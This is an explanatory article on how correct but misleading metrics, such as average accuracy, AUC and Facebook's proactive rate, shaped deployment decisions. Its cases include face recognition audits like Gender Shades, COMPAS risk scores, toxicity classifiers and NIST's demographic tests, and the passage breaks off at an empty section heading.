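# How misleading safety metrics shaped the deployment of machine learning systems

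## How a good score can hide a failing system

Machine learning systems are computer programs that find patterns in past examples and apply them to new cases. Police forces use them to match faces, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and websites to pick out abusive comments. All of them make mistakes, so developers test them and summarise the results in numbers. Those numbers go to the people who decide whether to buy a system, switch it on or keep it running.

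A *headline metric* is the single figure that a developer or operator presents as evidence that a system works or is safe. A *deployment decision* is a choice to release, buy, configure, keep using, restrict or withdraw a system. In face recognition, criminal risk scoring, toxicity detection and content moderation, systems with favourable headline metrics have also had serious failures. This can happen even when the metric is calculated correctly, because the calculation can leave out the errors that matter.

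### The four kinds of system

Face recognition software compares a photograph of a face with stored photographs and returns a score for how alike they are. Verification checks a person against one claimed identity, as at an office door. Identification searches a whole collection for a match, and someone such as a police officer then decides what to do about the person returned. Related programs guess gender or age from a face. Vendors cite accuracy or low error rates in laboratory tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, has run such tests for decades on mugshots, webcam images and press photographs, as Barocas, Guo and colleagues note in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021).

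A recidivism score estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, is one of the most widely used. It combines a questionnaire with official records to produce a score from 1 to 10 that judges, probation officers and parole officers consult. Northpointe's main metric was AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. In its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe describes an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 as "moderate to strong" accuracy and places COMPAS broadly in that range.

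Toxicity classifiers give a short piece of text a score between 0 and 1. The de facto standard, Perspective API, is a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw opened in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Publishers use the scores to help moderators sort comments. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 241 papers for *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) and found that researchers also use the scores to filter language models' training text and to grade the models' output. The early evidence that the classifier worked was its good performance on a test set, a batch of labelled comments that developers hold back from training.

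Facebook's moderation software scans posts, photos, videos and comments for material that breaks the platform's rules. Facebook may then remove an item, cover it with a warning or disable the account behind it. The headline metric was the *proactive rate*, the share of the content Facebook acted on that it found before a user reported it. In *Proactive rate*, a page of definitions, Facebook's parent company Meta calls the metric an indicator of "how effectively we detect violations". Facebook also publishes *prevalence*, the estimated share of content views that were of rule-breaking content.

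### Counting the errors

An evaluator can sort any system's decisions into four categories. In an invented case, police cameras scan a million faces, 100 of which belong to people on a wanted list. The software correctly flags 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 (true positives) | about 1,000 (false positives) | 1,090 |
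| No alert | 10 (false negatives) | 998,900 (true negatives) | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Each common measure divides the count in one box, or the sum of two, by some total. "Positive" here means that the person is actually on the list, regardless of the software's output.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of real positives in the population that the system scans | 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01% |
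| Recall | Share of real positives that the system flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False negative rate | Share of real positives that the system misses (one minus recall) | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| False positive rate | Share of real negatives that the system wrongly flags | 1,000 of 999,900, or 0.1% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that are really positive | 90 of 1,090, or 8.3% |
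| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | 998,990 of 1,000,000, or 99.9% |

Eleven in twelve of the system's alerts are wrong, but an officer who knows only that the false positive rate is 0.1% may well conclude that one in a thousand is. The false positive rate is the share of innocent passers-by who trigger an alert, while precision is the share of alerts that are correct. When positives are rare, a system with a very low false positive rate can still have low precision. Accuracy is even less helpful. Software that never raised an alert would be right about 999,900 people out of a million, so it would be more accurate than this system, even though it would catch nobody.

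Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, writes the relation as a formula. Let b be the base rate and let L, the likelihood ratio, be recall divided by the false positive rate. Then

precision = 1 / (1 + (1 − b) / (b × L)).

In the face-scanning example, L is 900, but there are 9,999 people off the list for every person on it, so L would have to reach 9,999 for half the alerts to be right. At the same recall, that would require a false positive rate of about 0.009%, roughly one-eleventh of the rate above. Pollanen writes about predicting violent re-arrest, where the base rate is 3%. For half of those flags to be right, L would have to be about 32, far above the 2 to 6 he estimates for existing tools.

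Most systems compute a score, then flag a case or return a match if the score is above a *threshold* that somebody has to choose. Suppose the police raise their threshold, and false alerts fall from 1,000 to 100 while the number of wanted people caught falls from 90 to 70. Precision rises to 41%, but the police miss twenty more wanted people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrongful stop is compared with a missed suspect, which statistics cannot settle. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in judicial decision making, raises the same difficulty for courts, with the example of whether a 35% risk of reoffending should count as high.

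AUC ("area under the curve") covers every threshold at once, so it does not require choosing one. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing achieves 0.5 and a perfect ranking achieves 1. Since AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a buyer cannot tell from it how many people a given threshold will wrongly flag or how often a flag will be right.

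A risk tool is *calibrated* if, among cases given a certain risk, the stated share turn out positive. If it assigns a 30% risk to each of 200 defendants, about 60 of them should reoffend. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a study of criminal justice tools, points out that a high AUC does not imply calibration. Halving every score leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but turns a stated risk of 60% into 30%. Calibration does not imply a high AUC either. Pollanen proves that rescaling scores without changing their order preserves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold, so recalibration can correct the stated probabilities without making the tool better at distinguishing defendants who will reoffend from those who won't.

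COMPAS scores are deciles, not probabilities. Northpointe ranks a defendant's raw score against those of a comparison group of offenders, called the norm group. A score of 8 means that the defendant ranks above at least 70% of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending.

### Five ways a correct figure misleads

The measures above are well defined, but a score can mislead when it averages over groups, uses an uninformative denominator, relies on a proxy label, comes from test data unlike the data in use, or is calculated at a different threshold from the one used in operation. Several of these problems can affect the same figure.

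An average can hide poor performance on a small group. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 people, with 99% accuracy for 900 of them and 70% for the other 100. It gets 961 right, so the developer can truthfully advertise 96.1% accuracy. Yet the smaller group has thirty times the error rate, and 30 of the 39 mistakes fall on a tenth of the people. Barocas and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a system that is right about all 90 members of one group and wrong about all 10 members of another still scores 90%. The average also depends on who is in the test. If the two groups in the first example had been equal in size, the same system would have scored 84.5%.

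The usual remedy is *disaggregated evaluation*, which means reporting performance separately for each group of people or type of case. US regulators already require it of clinical trials, by race, gender and age. But the evaluator has to choose the groups, and a system that performs tolerably for women and for dark-skinned people can still fail dark-skinned women. A gap between groups can also be hard to interpret. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that performs as well as possible for every group will not generally perform equally across them, because the underlying data differ. It can also be proved that when base rates differ between groups, some error measures must differ too. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but its size alone does not identify the cause.

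A rate can also mislead when its denominator leaves out relevant cases. Meta calculates its proactive rate by dividing the items it found and acted on before any user reported them by all the items it acted on, so violations that nobody caught appear in neither number. If a platform had 10,000 rule-breaking posts and removed 1,000 of them, 970 before any user complained, its proactive rate would be 97% with 9,000 violations still up. Meta acknowledges that the rate omits undetected violations. It also explains that the rate could jump with no change in the technology. If spammers posted the same malicious link ten million times and the software caught it before any user reported it, the rate would rise during the attack and fall afterwards.

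Precision also leaves missed cases out of its denominator. A moderator who removes only the most blatant posts will rarely remove one by mistake. When Meta reported precision above 90% on Facebook, Social Media Today objected that a company removing far less content will make fewer mistakes.

The proxy label is a more fundamental problem, because it affects the answers against which evaluators mark the system. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct and its operationalization. A construct is the thing of interest, such as socioeconomic status or the risk of reoffending, which nobody can observe directly. An operationalization is an observable quantity used in its place, such as income for socioeconomic status. This substitution always rests on assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms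 in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from assumptions that developers left unstated or never tested.

The documentation for COMPAS defines recidivism as a new misdemeanour or felony arrest within two years. Police arrest some people who have committed no crime and never arrest many who have, so a validation study built on this label measures how well the tool predicts arrest. How well it predicts crime also depends on how evenly police make arrests. The gap between predicting arrest and predicting crime would remain even with a better algorithm, and a higher AUC would not reveal it.

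Jacobs and Wallach's clearest example comes from health care, where hospitals in the United States use models to find the patients who would gain most from extra support. Several of these models predict future costs, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs cost the most. But patients with poor access to care cost less at the same level of sickness, so a model could predict costs perfectly and still select the wrong patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

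To detect failures of this kind, Jacobs and Wallach describe several tests of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers can check whether the measure covers the whole construct, whether it accidentally tracks something else, and whether it predicts related facts that were used in neither the model nor its label. They can also check whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, but this test can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that also treat arrests as crimes, which would be falsely reassuring. The same concern applies to toxicity scores. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the people labelling the training comments were told that either was enough. Agreement with those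 labels is therefore weak evidence that the classifier measures what Jigsaw defined.

Even with the right label, a test measures performance only on the test data. Google recounts in *Pinpointing the Bias* that Jigsaw's toxicity model did well on its test set, and that the team also checked the labels for accuracy. Users then found that the model was flagging harmless comments that mentioned race, religion or gender. The labels were correct, but most of the training comments containing such words were toxic, so the model had learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. A test set drawn from the same source would have the same skew, so relying on these words would raise the model's score.

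Test data can also have the wrong mix of cases. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, which few real comment sections resemble. A hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a precision of 90% on a balanced collection. On a site where one comment in twenty is toxic, the same classifier would produce 45 correct flags and 95 wrong ones per 1,000 comments, a precision of 32%.

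For face recognition, the mismatch between test and use is often physical. As Barocas and colleagues observe, laboratory images may not reproduce the lighting and poses at a real entrance, and an image-only test leaves out the guard who decides whether to trust the system's result. Northpointe gives a related warning about its norm groups. If the comparison group contains unusually violent offenders, a low violence score does not necessarily indicate a low risk.

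A figure measured at one threshold describes the system only at that threshold, and an operator who changes the setting will get different error rates. AUC has a subtler version of this problem. As *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) explains, it gives every operating point equal weight, including thresholds that the operator would never choose. The algorithm with the higher AUC can therefore perform worse across the narrow range that an organisation with limited staff can actually use, and a buyer who picks by AUC will then choose the wrong algorithm even though the AUC figure is accurate.

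COMPAS has no obvious threshold for flagging a defendant. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The news organisation ProPublica treated every score above low as a flag in its main count of errors, explaining in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that Northpointe's guidance described medium and high scores as attracting more interest from supervising agencies. A court that reacted only to scores of 8 and above would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more of those who go on to reoffend. The AUC calculated from the ten-point scores would be the same with either threshold.

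### False figures and uninformative ones

A figure can be false because of a calculation error, a biased sample or a lie. Checking the calculations can expose false figures, but it won't show when an accurate figure is uninformative because it measures something other than what readers want to know.

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) contains an examination by the accounting firm Ernst & Young of Facebook's moderation statistics for the last quarter of 2021. The accountants concluded that Meta's assertions about its controls and calculations were "fairly stated, in all material respects", but declined to give any assurance about how Meta identified, labelled or acted on violating content. Both positions are reasonable for an accountant. However, the favourable conclusion does not show how well Facebook catches hate speech, because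 the examination covered the calculation of the proactive rate and did not assess whether the rate was a good measure of detection.

The proactive rate is a fair measure of how much of the reporting work users still do, but a poor measure of how much abuse gets through. Such figures last partly because an operator can defend them as accurate, and they are usually useful for some purpose. An outside advisory group judged the proactive rate and Facebook's other two measures reasonable, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019).

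### Gate, justification, defence

A misleading metric does harm through a decision only if it influenced that decision, and its influence can be large or nonexistent. A metric can serve as a *gate*, which a system must pass before it goes into use, as a *justification* for a choice already made on other grounds, such as cost or pressure to act, or as a *defence* against critics once the system is running. The same figure may serve all three purposes at different times.

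A metric serves as a gate if a worse number would have changed the decision. Evidence of a gate has to date from before the decision, such as a minimum score in a contract or a launch that managers postponed after a bad result. Barocas and colleagues recommend this use, proposing that development teams break results down by group before release to decide whether a system is ready. Northpointe built outcome studies into most of its pilots, and these could have served as gates, provided that the agency had set a minimum in advance and was prepared to reject the system.

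It is harder to establish that a score led an official to choose a system, because an official who has already chosen one has an incentive to present the score as the reason. A document's date and intended audience help. Northpointe wrote its guide for people who use COMPAS, so the agency has normally bought the system by the time a probation officer reads the guide's AUC table. The table may reassure the officer, but its inclusion in the guide is not evidence that an AUC persuaded anyone to buy COMPAS.

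The use of metrics for defence is the easiest to document because it happens in public. In October 2021, Facebook (2021) responded to criticism of its record on hate speech by pointing out that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems detected over 97% before anyone reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. In the same post, the company conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and asked readers to judge the company by prevalence instead.

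## Outside tests of commercial face-analysis software

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, sold developers access to software that labelled the person in a photograph "male" or "female". None of the three companies' documentation gave an accuracy figure for this feature on the standard test sets, and the terms of Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured the accuracy of all three products. Joy Buolamwini was a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. They sent photographs to each product and recorded the answers, as any customer could, without access to its inner workings.

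### Building a test that could find the failure

Researchers usually compare face software on a benchmark, a shared collection of labelled photographs. One of the best known, Labeled Faces in the Wild, consists of celebrity pictures. By one estimate, it is 77.5% male and 83.5% white. A face recognition system scored 97.35% on it in 2014, with no breakdown by race or gender.

Buolamwini and Gebru examined two newer collections. NIST had released IJB-A in 2015 with the explicit aim of geographic diversity, but 79.6% of its 500 people had lighter skin and only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. Adience, a 2014 benchmark for gender classification, was 86.2% lighter-skinned. A product could therefore be wrong about most darker-skinned women and still score well on either collection.

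The two researchers built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They picked Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and populations towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The researchers and a third person labelled each face for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The skin labels followed the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and judge cancer risk. The researchers grouped the first three types as "lighter" and the last three as "darker", partly because a judgement from a photograph can easily be off by one type. For gender they relied on names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

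"Gender Shades" grouped faces by skin type rather than race because people who share a racial label can look very different, and because racial categories vary between countries. Its new collection of faces was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

| Product, spring 2017 | Accuracy, all faces | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, darker-skinned men | Error, lighter-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men |
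|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's software had the best average accuracy, 93.7%, but the average hid a large gap between groups. The software got about 80 of the 1,270 faces wrong, including about 56 of the 271 darker-skinned women and none of the 385 lighter-skinned men. A buyer who saw only the average would expect one mistake in every sixteen faces, but the rate for darker-skinned women was one in five. With the mix of faces in IJB-A, an older benchmark, the same four error rates average 2.2%, so Microsoft could have advertised almost 98% accuracy for the same product.

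(The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but its columns for precision and recall appear to have swapped labels. For Microsoft and IBM, the group rates weighted by group size add up to the overall rate, as they should if each is simply the share of that group's faces that the software got wrong. The comparison between groups survives the slip.)

Sorting skin types into only two groups hid the highest error rates. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the error rate reached 47% for some of the women when the results were split by individual skin type, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

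Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern among the 437 South African members, whose portraits were consistent and whose skin types ranged widely. They checked this group separately because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, which might have explained the gap. In the South African group, Microsoft's software made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The researchers expected higher error rates on everyday pictures, because official portraits, with a cooperative subject facing the camera, are about as easy as photographs get. They could not tell whether skin colour itself caused the errors. Face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data might have caused them instead, and none of the companies had described that data.

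The companies had not published an average accuracy figure for these products, so it would be wrong to say that a misleading average sold them. Buolamwini and Gebru said only that a company "might justify the market readiness" of a classifier with such a figure. Some buyers went ahead with less evidence than that. In 2019, 134 tenants in Brooklyn opposed their landlord's plan to install a face recognition entry system from StoneLock. According to the tenants' filing, which Buolamwini described to Congress, the landlord had never asked how well the system worked for different groups, although more than 90% of the residents were people of color. StoneLock had tried to reassure the tenants by saying that 40% of Fortune 100 companies used its technology. That figure measured sales rather than accuracy, and a large corporation's workforce may be demographically quite different from the tenants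 of a Brooklyn apartment building.

### The re-test

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper with the company names removed. A *New York Times* article made the names public on 9 February 2018. Security researchers who find a flaw in software similarly warn the maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish.

IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the parliamentary portraits through the new versions for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not named: Amazon, because it was promoting its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small firm that had responded publicly to the first audit.

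| Product | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error, all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Software from Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Amazon's overall accuracy of 91.3% was higher than that of IBM or Face++ a year earlier, but its software failed in much the same way as theirs.

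There is good evidence that the first audit prompted the fixes. The companies released them within months of being notified, the largest gains were for the group highlighted in the audit, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when announcing their updates. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had measured their products in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Kairos had also known about the problem for months, so awareness alone had not been enough to fix it.

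On a collection that it had built to resemble the parliamentary one, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% in the re-test. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence, whereas the re-test counted every answer. Leaving out uncertain answers removes the hardest faces from the calculation, and it may remove more faces from some groups than from others. In 2017, IBM's confidence scores had been close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but had ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A customer who applied IBM's cut-off would get fewer wrong answers about these women but more cases with no answer, and IBM's error rate doesn't show how many.

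### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the results within days. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, the general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, called the paper misleading. His main objection was that it tested Rekognition's feature for describing a face, including its apparent gender, and not the separate feature for matching a face to a person. The two used different technology and training data, he said, so errors in guessing gender could not measure errors in identifying suspects. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made the same point in its *Note to Press* (2019), saying the two features were as different as "apple trees and apple sauce".

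Amazon was right on the narrow point that a 31% error rate in guessing gender does not mean police searches go wrong 31% of the time, and press coverage often blurred the two. Buolamwini replied in her testimony that software that describes faces can itself do harm, for example by letting police search video for people of a certain skin tone, and that lawmakers should regulate the whole family of products. She also argued that picking one person out of thousands or millions is harder than choosing between two labels, which is a reason to test matching separately. When NIST did so later in 2019, it found large differences between demographic groups in matching software. Amazon's distinction also means that companies that improved their gender classifiers did not thereby show that their matching had improved.

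Wood also objected that the researchers had used an old version and had not stated their confidence threshold. They had tested in August 2018, and Amazon had updated the software in November. Any outside test of an online service can go out of date because the company can change the product. In one of its own tests of the new version, AWS had used more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups and found "no significant difference" in the accuracy of gender classification. But Amazon gave no error rates, and it sorted people by ethnicity, which is a poor stand-in for skin type.

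In its second test, Amazon searched for parliamentary portraits among a million other faces and found no false matches at 99% confidence. That is a good result for false positives, but Amazon did not report the false negative rate, which a high threshold increases.

### Which threshold counts?

Amazon had already had this dispute over the matching feature of Rekognition, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, tested in July 2018. Snow (2018) describes the test in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the software and searched them for every sitting member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with someone in an arrest photograph. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of color, who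 made up about 20% of Congress.

Those proportions imply a false match for roughly one in ten members of color and one in twenty-five other members, though with only 28 false matches, chance could account for part of that difference. The overall error rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per member or per comparison. The software falsely matched 28 of 535 members, or 5.2%. But it had compared each member with 25,000 photographs, more than 13 million pairs in all, and was wrong on about one pair in 480,000. The per-member rate is closer to what a person would want to know before an officer ran a search on their face.

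Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score, and by default it returned those scoring 80% or more. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) includes extracts from the reply, in which Amazon says 80% is suitable for many general uses but not for public safety, where it recommends 99%. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*, Amazon repeated the experiment at 99%, with more than thirty times as many faces to search, and got no false matches for members of Congress.

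The two results are compatible, because false matches should fall as the threshold rises. The disagreement was over which threshold represented police use, and Amazon's statements about this were inconsistent. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* lists the thresholds Amazon had named. A 2017 blog post that Amazon wrote with the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, explained how to search arrest photographs and set the threshold at 85%. On the day the ACLU published its test, Amazon said it advised police to use 95%, and the next day it said 99%. The ACLU also found a page on Amazon's website that showed 80% in an example of verifying a user by face.

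A spokesperson for the same sheriff's office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. At least one police customer, then, did not use the software at the 99% threshold where Amazon reported a perfect score. The ACLU's test did not reproduce the office's practice either, but it measured the product as Amazon shipped it.

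Amazon's remaining defence was that police used Rekognition almost exclusively to narrow down possible matches, and that a person reviewed the results. The ACLU had not tested that review, so its 28 false matches would not necessarily have led to wrongful arrests. Review helps only if the reviewer will overrule the software. AI researchers who urged Amazon in an open letter to stop selling Rekognition to police warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. Neither side had data on how often officers rejected a bad match.

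### The withdrawals of June 2020

Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police for almost a year and a half after the re-test. In June 2020, IBM announced that it was leaving the face recognition market and shut down its service. Within days, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, with an exception for organisations such as those that look for missing children, and Microsoft said that it would not let US police use its face recognition until a federal law regulated the technology.

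The audits cannot have been the immediate cause of Amazon's pause on police use of its facial recognition software. By then the first audit had been public for more than two years and the re-test for more than one, and the error rates had not changed that month. The politics of policing had changed, and Amazon acted after two weeks of protests over the murder of George Floyd, as ITPro's *Amazon halts police use of its facial recognition tech* notes. In a short statement, Amazon gave a different reason, that a pause "might give Congress enough time" to write rules. Bloomberg News' *Amazon will pause use of facial recognition software by police* (2020) calls the decision "a major course change" for one of the technology's most strident defenders.

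Microsoft's case is the most telling because its error rate for darker-skinned women on the parliamentary portraits had been down to 1.5% for almost two years when it withdrew from police sales. Something other than its score on that test must have led to the decision.

The audits probably did influence what the protests achieved. Protests against police violence would not necessarily have drawn attention to face recognition software, but by 2020 the audits had made the connection familiar. Amazon shareholders had cited the first audit when they asked the company to stop selling the software to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco had banned city agencies from using the technology in May 2019. The audits seem to deserve credit for the product fixes of 2018 and for making face recognition an obvious thing for a company to give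 up in 2020, though the protests determined the timing.

In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause until further notice. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guessed gender, age and emotion from a face, closing them to new customers at once and to existing ones a year later. By then its gender classifier did very well on the test that had embarrassed the company. Microsoft cited privacy and the risk of stereotyping and discrimination, problems that a lower error rate does not remove. Buolamwini and Gebru had called the two-way division of gender "reductionist", and an accuracy figure based on two labels cannot be used to measure how such software treats people whom neither label fits.

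### Fixing the test instead of the product

An outsider with a good set of photographs can prove that a product fails without its maker's permission. One bad result is enough, which is why two researchers could show that an average accuracy of 93.7% was misleading. It is much harder for an outsider to prove that a product works, because they test only one version on one task with one collection of faces, and they don't learn who uses the software or what those people do with its results.

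A company that knows the test can also tune its model to it. The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* quotes Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, as saying that the company's new model was "much more balanced in terms of accuracy" on the test that Buolamwini had used. The model could have improved generally or only on faces like those in the test. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company before the re-test, which makes simple memorisation unlikely. But the paper named the six parliaments and explained the labelling, so any company could have assembled a close copy, and IBM did build a similar collection. Because the re-test used the original portraits, it cannot show whether the gains carry over to other faces. That would require a second balanced collection, unknown to the companies.

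The same weakness would affect an official standard. A witness before the House Oversight Committee warned that narrow requirements could become "checkbox certification", which vendors would cite as proof of safety wherever their software was used. A published audit would then become the next headline metric. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), who include people from both audits, also warned that well-meant audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect. IBM, for example, responded to the first audit by building Diversity in Faces, a collection meant to make its training data more varied, from photographs that Flickr users had posted under open licences. Those users could not have known that their pictures would help train face recognition software.

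## Government laboratory tests and police face recognition

The two audits measured how well software guesses a person's gender, and Amazon was right that matching faces is a different task. Outsiders can rarely test matching on a large scale because they would need millions of photographs of identified people. Governments have such photographs from arrests, visa applications and border crossings, and their laboratories can ask developers to submit software for testing.

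### How a one-to-many search works

An investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, the *probe*, and searches a collection of pictures of known people, the *gallery*. The software scores how similar the probe is to each gallery picture and returns either a fixed number of the highest-scoring pictures or only those that score above a threshold.

Recall is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, anyone the software returns is the wrong person. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of these searches that return at least one face.

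Investigators sometimes search without a threshold. The software then always returns its closest faces, however poor the resemblance, so its false positive rate is 100%. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's main report on demographic differences, points out that gaps between groups in the software's false positive rate don't matter in these searches, because every search returns the same number of candidates. The outcome depends on the person who reviews them.

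With a threshold, the size of the gallery matters. Suppose that any two different people have a probability p of scoring above the threshold, and that each comparison is independent. A search of N pictures then returns at least one wrong face with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, the result is 1% for a gallery of 10,000, about 16% for 180,000 and almost 100% for 19 million. The formula is only a guide, because some algorithms keep the rate roughly steady as the gallery grows. But it shows why an algorithm with a low error rate on a small gallery may have a much higher one on a police force's large gallery.

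### What NIST found

Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

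False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. On mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had more false positives than men. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, though NIST did not try to establish causes. Better photography reduced false negatives, but large differences between groups in false positives remained.

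For one-to-many search, NIST built galleries that varied one characteristic at a time. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to the report, describes one gallery of 800,000 Black and 800,000 white men aged 21 to 40. NIST searched this gallery for 100,000 men of each race who were in it and 100,000 of each who were not. It chose thresholds that produced a fixed false positive rate for white men, then measured the rate for Black men at those thresholds.

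Comparisons between groups need a fixed threshold because a real system uses one setting for everybody. Many academic studies had instead compared groups' false negative rates at equal false positive rates, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold. This method hides differences in false positive rates, which turned out to be the largest.

Grother and colleagues could detect no demographic gap in false positives in one-to-many algorithms from a few developers, including Idemia and NEC, and an NEC algorithm was on many measures the most accurate they had tested. A buyer who asked for both high accuracy and a small gap could therefore have had them. But developers had little reason to compete on reducing the gap. The report acknowledges that a main incentive for companies entering NIST's tests had been to reduce false negatives overall, and says that NIST planned to report results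 in a way that would push them towards equal false positive rates.

NIST now publishes such results in a running table, and the gaps remain large for some products. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, gives the example of an algorithm whose false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women, and about 19 times higher for West African women, than for East European women. Another algorithm's rates stayed within a factor of three. The test gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian as East European women, which gave the software more chances to err, but that accounts for only a small part of the 200-fold gap. The gallery contained fewer than half as many West African as East European women, so their numbers do not explain their higher rate.

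Average accuracy has improved a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors in NIST's evaluations at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. But according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a vendor, the federation also found that the top-performing system of March 2025 had 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 as for East European men aged 35 to 50. A ratio between the extremes of many groups will always look large, but a buyer still can't assume that the product with the best overall accuracy works equally well for everyone.

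### The test of the UK police algorithm

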